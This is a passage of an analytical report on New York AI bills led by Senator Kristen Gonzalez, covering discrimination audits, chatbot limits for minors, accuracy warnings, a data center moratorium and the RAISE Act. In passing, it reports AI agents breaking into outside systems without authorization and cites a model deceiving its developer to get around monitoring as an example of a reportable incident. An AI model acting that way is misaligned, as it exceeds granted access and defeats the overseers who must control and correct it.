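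Kara Williams of the advocacy group EPIC gave the better reply, that people can't use their existing rights if they don't know AI played a part in a decision. The conclusion of Gonzalez's report relies more on a weaker argument, that existing laws require proof of discriminatory intent. Senator Julia Salazar had pointed out at the hearing that fair housing law can apply to discriminatory effects even without intent. The report also presents the disputed error rate of UnitedHealthcare's tool as a finding.

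Pena argued instead that well-designed AI can reduce discrimination, because human bias is often inconsistent and unrecorded, while a company can document and correct software. That may well be true of some tools, but only testing can show whether a particular tool is fairer than the people it replaces. The argument therefore supports testing more than it supports leaving companies alone.

The most useful disagreement was over audits. Industry witnesses said there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm, replied that his company already certifies organizations under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He said certification costs $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and toward the lower end of that range in each of the next two. Schellman would gain business from an audit requirement, but the price is still useful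 evidence. The Business Council's memo cites the price as too high for small firms, but also says that no accredited auditors exist.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, said the AI auditing field was small because companies had chosen not to fund it. If companies really didn't know how to audit their products, she argued, they shouldn't release them. She conceded that automated tests work at scale but can miss problems in a particular setting, while expert testing is slow and expensive.

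The two sides agreed on more than their positions suggest. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that supported the bill, shared Pena's complaint that existing frameworks don't define what it takes to pass, and wanted New York to write its own standard. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance supported mandatory impact assessments by both developers and deployers in high-risk uses, as long as companies could do them internally. That is a substantial concession from an industry group and would have been a reasonable starting point for a compromise.

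### The rewritten bill

Gonzalez amended the bill on May 29, 2026, and the Senate passed it on June 3. The New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B* accepts many of the critics' demands:

| | S1169A (2025) | S1169B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the audit, notice and appeal rules | Attorney general and harmed individuals | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | $25,000 for developers, $10,000 for deployers |
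| First notice | Five business days before use | At the start of the company's dealings with the person |
| Human involvement | On request, by opt-out or appeal | Review of every high-risk decision, plus appeals |
| Audits | Independent | Independent, or in-house if the cost exceeds 1% of the company's value; ISO 42001 accepted |
| Reports | To the attorney general, then a public database | To the Department of Financial Services, with no public database |
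| Exclusions | No express exclusion for government | Government bodies and radiology; policing is off the list of decisions |

At Manimbo's prices, companies worth less than about $2 million to $5 million could use the in-house option. That answers much of the objection about small firms, though an employee is less free than an outsider to report bad news.

The human review rule probably makes the bill more expensive for large deployers. The lender in the example above would have to review all 100,000 decisions, including the approvals. At ten minutes each, that is almost 17,000 hours a year, or the work of about eight full-time employees. Friedler had suggested at the hearing that human review could preserve some jobs, and here it would. Reviewers would also be tempted to approve whatever the software recommends, although the bill requires them to understand the system's limits and have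 the power to overrule it.

Accepting ISO 42001 could weaken the audits. The standard covers how an organization manages AI, including whether it assesses impacts, assigns responsibility and monitors performance. Manimbo told the hearing that it doesn't regulate what an AI system produces. A lender with good procedures might therefore pass without an outside auditor comparing its error rates for groups A and B, the comparison most important to the bill's purpose.

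BillTrack50's *NY S01169* describes S1169B as enforced by the attorney general, but the bill's text doesn't clearly leave all enforcement to that office. The bill adds the duty of reasonable care to the state's Human Rights Law, which already lets people bring discrimination claims themselves. Individuals could probably use that law to sue a company for failing to prevent discrimination, though not over a missing audit or notice.

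The changes didn't win the bill more votes. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* records Senate votes of 51 to 8 on S1169A and 48 to 13 on S1169B. Robert Ortt, the Republican leader, voted for both, so the bill has had bipartisan support. The obstacle is the Assembly, where FastDemocracy shows no action since the Senate sent it S1169B on June 3. The legislature adjourned that week, and the bill will die at the end of 2026 unless the Assembly returns to pass it.

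The AI bills that did pass both houses in 2026 were mostly narrower, covering subjects such as companion chatbots and pricing based on personal data, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The harm in one product is easier to explain, and a bill about it doesn't have to define every important decision in the economy.

### Bores's bill and the Colorado model

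Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, has a competing proposal, the *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act*, modeled on Colorado's 2024 AI law. It also deals with algorithmic discrimination and would require documentation, risk management and disclosure. Its definition of discrimination is narrower, covering "unlawful" differences in treatment where Gonzalez's bill covers "unjustified" ones. Companies could more easily predict what "unlawful" covers, because courts have spent decades deciding what counts as unlawful discrimination.

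Bores's bill has never left the Assembly's consumer affairs committee, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"*. He has also cosponsored the Assembly version of S1169B, so the two sponsors aren't really rivals.

At the January hearing, Chris Gilrein of TechNet called Colorado a warning because it was the only state to have passed a broad law on algorithmic bias and was still delaying it while people argued over the details. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before companies had to comply with its main duties. This weakens the case for Bores's bill, and Gonzalez can no longer cite Colorado as a state with similar rules. But it doesn't prove the duties were unworkable, because the state was also facing lawsuits over them.

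### Personal data

Gonzalez's own record on data privacy is limited. She told Pluribus News in early 2025 that good rules for companies need "a foundation of privacy", and named the New York Privacy Act, a general consumer privacy bill, among her priorities for the year. But she left the bill out of the eight-bill package she announced that May.

Her committee handles privacy bills. It passed 11 bills in February 2026, and the Senate listed facial recognition among the topics of its announcement about them. A chair who lets a colleague's bill advance deserves some credit, but less than the bill's sponsor. It is unclear whether Gonzalez sponsored any of the legislature's measures on biometric, location or health data, including the 2023 provisions on abortion-related data. Senator Liz Krueger sponsored the best-known recent privacy bill, the Health Information Privacy Act (S929), which Hochul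 vetoed in December 2025.

The New York AI Act would do little to fill the gap. Both versions ban social scoring, in which a system rates people's trustworthiness from their behavior and the score leads to unfair treatment, but neither gives people a general right to see, correct or delete their data. Maren Hurley-Matz of the New Economy Project, which gives legal help to low-income New Yorkers, told the hearing about cash-advance apps that require access to workers' financial data, use AI to predict their paydays, and debit their accounts automatically. Under either version, an app that used AI to set a loan's terms would have to tell the borrower and offer an appeal, but it could keep collecting the data.

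## Chatbots, data centers and the contrast with frontier-safety bills

Gonzalez's narrower bills got further in 2026 than the New York AI Act. Both houses passed three of them. Hochul signed one, on chatbots for children, and vetoed another, on accuracy warnings. The third would stop permits for large new data centers for a year, and Hochul had not acted on it as of November 23. None of the three deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, which Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores addressed in the RAISE Act.

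### Companion chatbots for minors

S9051B, which Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bars companies from offering under-18s AI companions with certain features. Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media. Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, which passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Going by BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* and a summary from the law firm Fox Rothschild, a companion may not:

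- encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating;
- promote sexual content;
- discourage a minor from seeking help from trusted adults;
- suggest that it is human, or mislead the user about whether it is sentient;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or act as an authority figure;
- present its output as personal opinion, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user.

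The attorney general can sue violators. The original bill also let individuals sue and required the attorney general to write rules on how companies should work out a user's age, according to BillTrack50. It is unclear whether individuals' right to sue survived two rounds of amendments.

The law's best-known supporters are Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide after what they call a harmful relationship with a chatbot. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled several lawsuits over minors' use of their chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that three in four teenagers use AI companions. That figure doesn't measure harm, and a settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death. But the first five bans need little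 evidence to justify them, because a child loses very little when a chatbot can't pose as a human friend.

The last two are harder to apply. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for comments on an essay. "Your opening is excellent" could be useful feedback or flattery, and "I think the second paragraph drags" is phrased as an opinion. A cautious company might make its chatbot duller for teenagers or block them. The law also works only if companies know who is under 18, which probably means more age checks for adults too.

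A related Gonzalez bill, S7263, would make companies liable when a chatbot impersonates a licensed professional, such as a therapist, and gives a substantive answer that harms the user. Its latest reported step was passage by her committee on February 25, 2026, so it faces the same end-of-year deadline as the New York AI Act. S9051B gives minors part of the same protection by barring companion chatbots from claiming a professional relationship with them. Without S7263, an adult who follows bad advice from a chatbot calling itself a doctor would still have to rely on general consumer and negligence law.

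### The veto of accuracy warnings

In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators, including Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel. They responded with a bill requiring anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, but Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

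Campbell gives no bill number, but the bill is A3411B, the Assembly version of Gonzalez's S934A. The sponsors and the requirement match, and the article links to a trade group's letter about A3411. The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies, also treated A3411B and S934A as the same bill in August, when it asked for a veto.

Hochul wrote that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might violate free-speech protections by covering artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Her point about art is a good one, because a notice that a generated image "may be inaccurate" helps nobody when the subject is imaginary. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had both lobbied Hochul on the bill.

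The American Fintech Council raised more practical problems. The bill treated a general chatbot the same as a bank's tool for checking payment dates, and it didn't explain how a voice assistant should "display" a notice. Customers might learn to ignore the warning or start to distrust correct information about their own accounts. The council asked that any future bill focus on general-purpose systems and exempt internal tools and ordinary customer service.

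CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to fines of up to $1,000 per violation and to vague words such as "inappropriate" and "consistently". It seems to have quoted an older draft, since the wording Campbell quotes is simpler and mentions only inaccuracy. CCIA also argued that courts have allowed compulsory warnings only when the science is beyond dispute. That understates how many ordinary factual disclosures the law requires, and it is hard to dispute that a generative AI system can be wrong.

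The case for the bill is that the notice is accurate and easy to add. ChatGPT already carries one, while X's chatbot Grok has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type. But the likely benefit was small. Other people were reading the answers in which Meta's chatbot defamed legislators, so a notice could have helped the legislators only by making those readers more skeptical.

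Free-speech concerns alone don't explain Hochul's choices well. Three weeks before the veto, she signed S9051B, which restricts what a chatbot may generate, and courts are usually more suspicious of such restrictions than of factual notices. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots, according to Willard and Campbell (2026), in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*. Both laws concern children, whom states have more freedom to protect. Vanel hopes to negotiate a new version of the vetoed bill with Hochul in 2027, and limiting it to general-purpose chatbots would answer most of the objections.

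### The data center bill

Gonzalez introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642) on June 1, 2026, and both houses passed it on June 4. The New York State Senate's press release *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also gives the number as S10462, a misprint. The Assembly vote was 102 to 39. The Senate vote was 44 to 16 according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, or 43 to 17 according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. Opponents had three days to study the combined text, although much of it came from older bills by Gonzalez and other senators.

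For one year, the Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue permits for new data centers with a peak load of 20 megawatts or more. The halt would not affect renewals, modifications or projects already under construction. During that time the department would study data centers' energy and water use, pollution and electronic waste. The bill's permanent rules include:

- a public hearing in the local community before the state approves a large data center;
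- separate electricity and water rate classes for data centers above 20 megawatts;
- compulsory investment in the host community by operators of those centers;
- energy efficiency goals for data centers above 5 megawatts;
- prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American-made iron and steel in the construction of data centers above 5 megawatts.

A rate class is a group of customers who pay for electricity on the same terms. Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on lines and substations that it needs only for new data centers, and it has a million other customers. If it spreads the cost evenly, each customer pays about $50 a year. A separate class for data centers lets regulators charge them instead, but doesn't guarantee it, because regulators still have to decide how to divide the costs.

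In June, 28 large data centers with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid. They averaged about 346 megawatts each, 17 times the bill's threshold. By August the total had passed 11,900 megawatts, nearly double the demand of all New York households, according to *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour*, published by Gonzalez's office. Both totals probably overstate what companies will build, because developers often apply for grid connections in several places and then choose one.

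Technology companies strongly oppose the bill. *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*, an analysis by the New York law firm Cuddy & Feder, emphasizes that online payments, streaming and national security rely on data centers. The most persuasive objection is that a halt in one state moves projects elsewhere. New York would lose construction work and tax revenue, while the country's data centers would use just as much power. Gonzalez's office responds that data centers bring few permanent local jobs.

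The rate classes are easier to defend than the halt, since they address household bills directly and a company willing to pay its full costs could still build. The halt does have one practical use, which is to keep developers from rushing to get permits before the study and the new rates are ready. The labor terms have little to do with electricity or water and would make construction more expensive, but they fit Gonzalez's view that workers should share in the gains from AI.

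In July 2026, Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers by executive order and then campaigned on it. Campbell describes the legislature's version as more stringent. The order weakens the case for signing the bill quickly, because a pause is already in place and the state has started planning an environmental study of data center development. Gonzalez submitted comments on the study's draft scope on November 6. But a governor can withdraw an executive order at any time, and a pause alone doesn't change who pays for the grid.

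Gonzalez has kept campaigning for the bill. From August 22 to 30 she toured the state with the environmental group Food & Water Watch, planning to visit more than a dozen active or proposed sites. In October she urged Hochul to sign the chatbot and data center bills in a City & State op-ed, *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026). She renewed her push for the data center bill on the day of a public discussion in Rochester (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer*, FingerLakes1.com, 2026). Hochul has until the end of December to sign or veto the bill.

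### The RAISE Act after Hochul's rewrite

The RAISE Act applies to the few companies that build frontier models. California's similar law, SB 53, defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The version that passed both houses in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In December, Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of its text with language from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislative leaders got some of the original text restored before Hochul signed the act that month, and a chapter amendment followed in 2026.

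New York's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. These requirements are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days, and must report as soon as it reasonably believes one has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the example of a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent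 risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, and fees from developers will fund the office. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, a tenth of the original maximum. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

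Hochul's rewrite left the RAISE Act relying on disclosure, as Gonzalez's government automation laws ended up doing. But the RAISE Act kept a regulator with its own staff and income, so its disclosure rules have a better chance of working than an inventory that agencies fill in themselves.

Gounardes's RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), which he introduced with Assemblymember Jordan Wright, would go much further. It focuses on AI systems that do AI research, out of concern that they could improve AI faster than people can check it. Major developers would report every quarter on their automated research and computing resources, assess risks every 90 days, and tell regulators within 72 hours if risk or automation rose significantly. State-licensed examiners would inspect the developers, and regulators could restrict some of their computing when serious risks arose.

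The bill would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation. It was still in the Senate Rules Committee in early November.

### How the two approaches compare

| Bill and status | Who must act | Trigger | Harm targeted | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S9051B, signed | Companies offering AI companions | A user under 18 | Self-harm, sexual content, emotional dependence | Remove banned features | Attorney general |
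| S10642, passed both houses | Data center developers and operators | 20 megawatts, or 5 for labor and efficiency terms | Utility bills, pollution, water use | Wait a year for permits, then meet new rules | State agencies, through permits and rates |
| New York AI Act (S1169B), passed the Senate | Developers and deployers | A high-risk use | Discrimination | Audits, notices, human review | Mainly the attorney general |
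| RAISE Act, signed | Large frontier developers | A frontier model or a critical safety incident | Catastrophe | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Financial services department |
| RAISE Act 2.0, in committee | Major AI developers | Growing risk or automated research | Catastrophe | Regular reports and outside examination | State regulators |

The sponsors of frontier-safety bills have a strong argument based on the scale of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 deaths a year on average. Lawsuits afterward would not be enough, because no company could pay for the damage. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that Gounardes compared the lack of rules to selling cars without brakes, and that OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The rules would apply to only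 a few rich companies, so they would cost most businesses nothing.

Events in 2026 made the argument more persuasive. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into outside systems without authorization, including those of several federal agencies. On September 9, Hochul said that warnings of catastrophe from the people building AI required government action and that states could not solve the problem alone (WLEA, *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I*, 2026).

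The case for Gonzalez's emphasis is that AI is already hurting people, most of whom frontier laws would not protect. *Testimony* (2026), submitted in writing to her January hearing, made this point about laws that cover only systems costing over $100 million to train and disasters causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cheap résumé filter can reject thousands of qualified people without coming near those thresholds. Legislators can also check whether a rule on present harms is working, for example by comparing rejection rates before and after it takes effect. It is much harder to tell whether the RAISE Act has prevented a catastrophe, because one might not have happened anyway.

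These arguments are compatible, and the sponsors have mostly supported one another's bills. Gonzalez included the RAISE Act in her May 2025 package. Bores carried the chatbot law in the Assembly and cosponsored the data center bill, according to PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. Gounardes voted for the chatbot bill in committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe*. Gonzalez's committee passed two of his bills in February, on AI training data and on labeling synthetic content.

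Gonzalez and Gounardes differ more in what they want to control. Her data center bill and his RAISE Act 2.0 both deal with computing, but she is concerned with the burden on people nearby and he with what the computers might produce. Her bill would do little to slow frontier AI, because developers can train models in other states, and his would not lower electricity bills. The two agendas also compete for time at the end of each session and for Hochul's willingness to sign, though there is little evidence that either has blocked the other.

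### Gonzalez on frontier risk

Gonzalez supports the RAISE Act, but it is less clear how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Her New York City Council testimony, which Lisa dates to October 5, 2026, was at a hearing where former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also appeared. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that one of them, the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Gonzalez's appearance at the hearing doesn't show that she shares his estimate.

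On November 13, Gonzalez issued a statement whose title refers to "Governor Hochul's Recent AI Safety Announcement". It was probably about a new state center that will study whether AI systems are safe and secure. Hochul had announced the center three days earlier, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The statement's title doesn't indicate whether Gonzalez approved.

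In September 2026, Gounardes and Bores called on AI labs to slow down. Gonzalez did not co-write the appeal, but that is no reason to think she disagreed, since Gounardes and Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act together and often issue joint statements about it.
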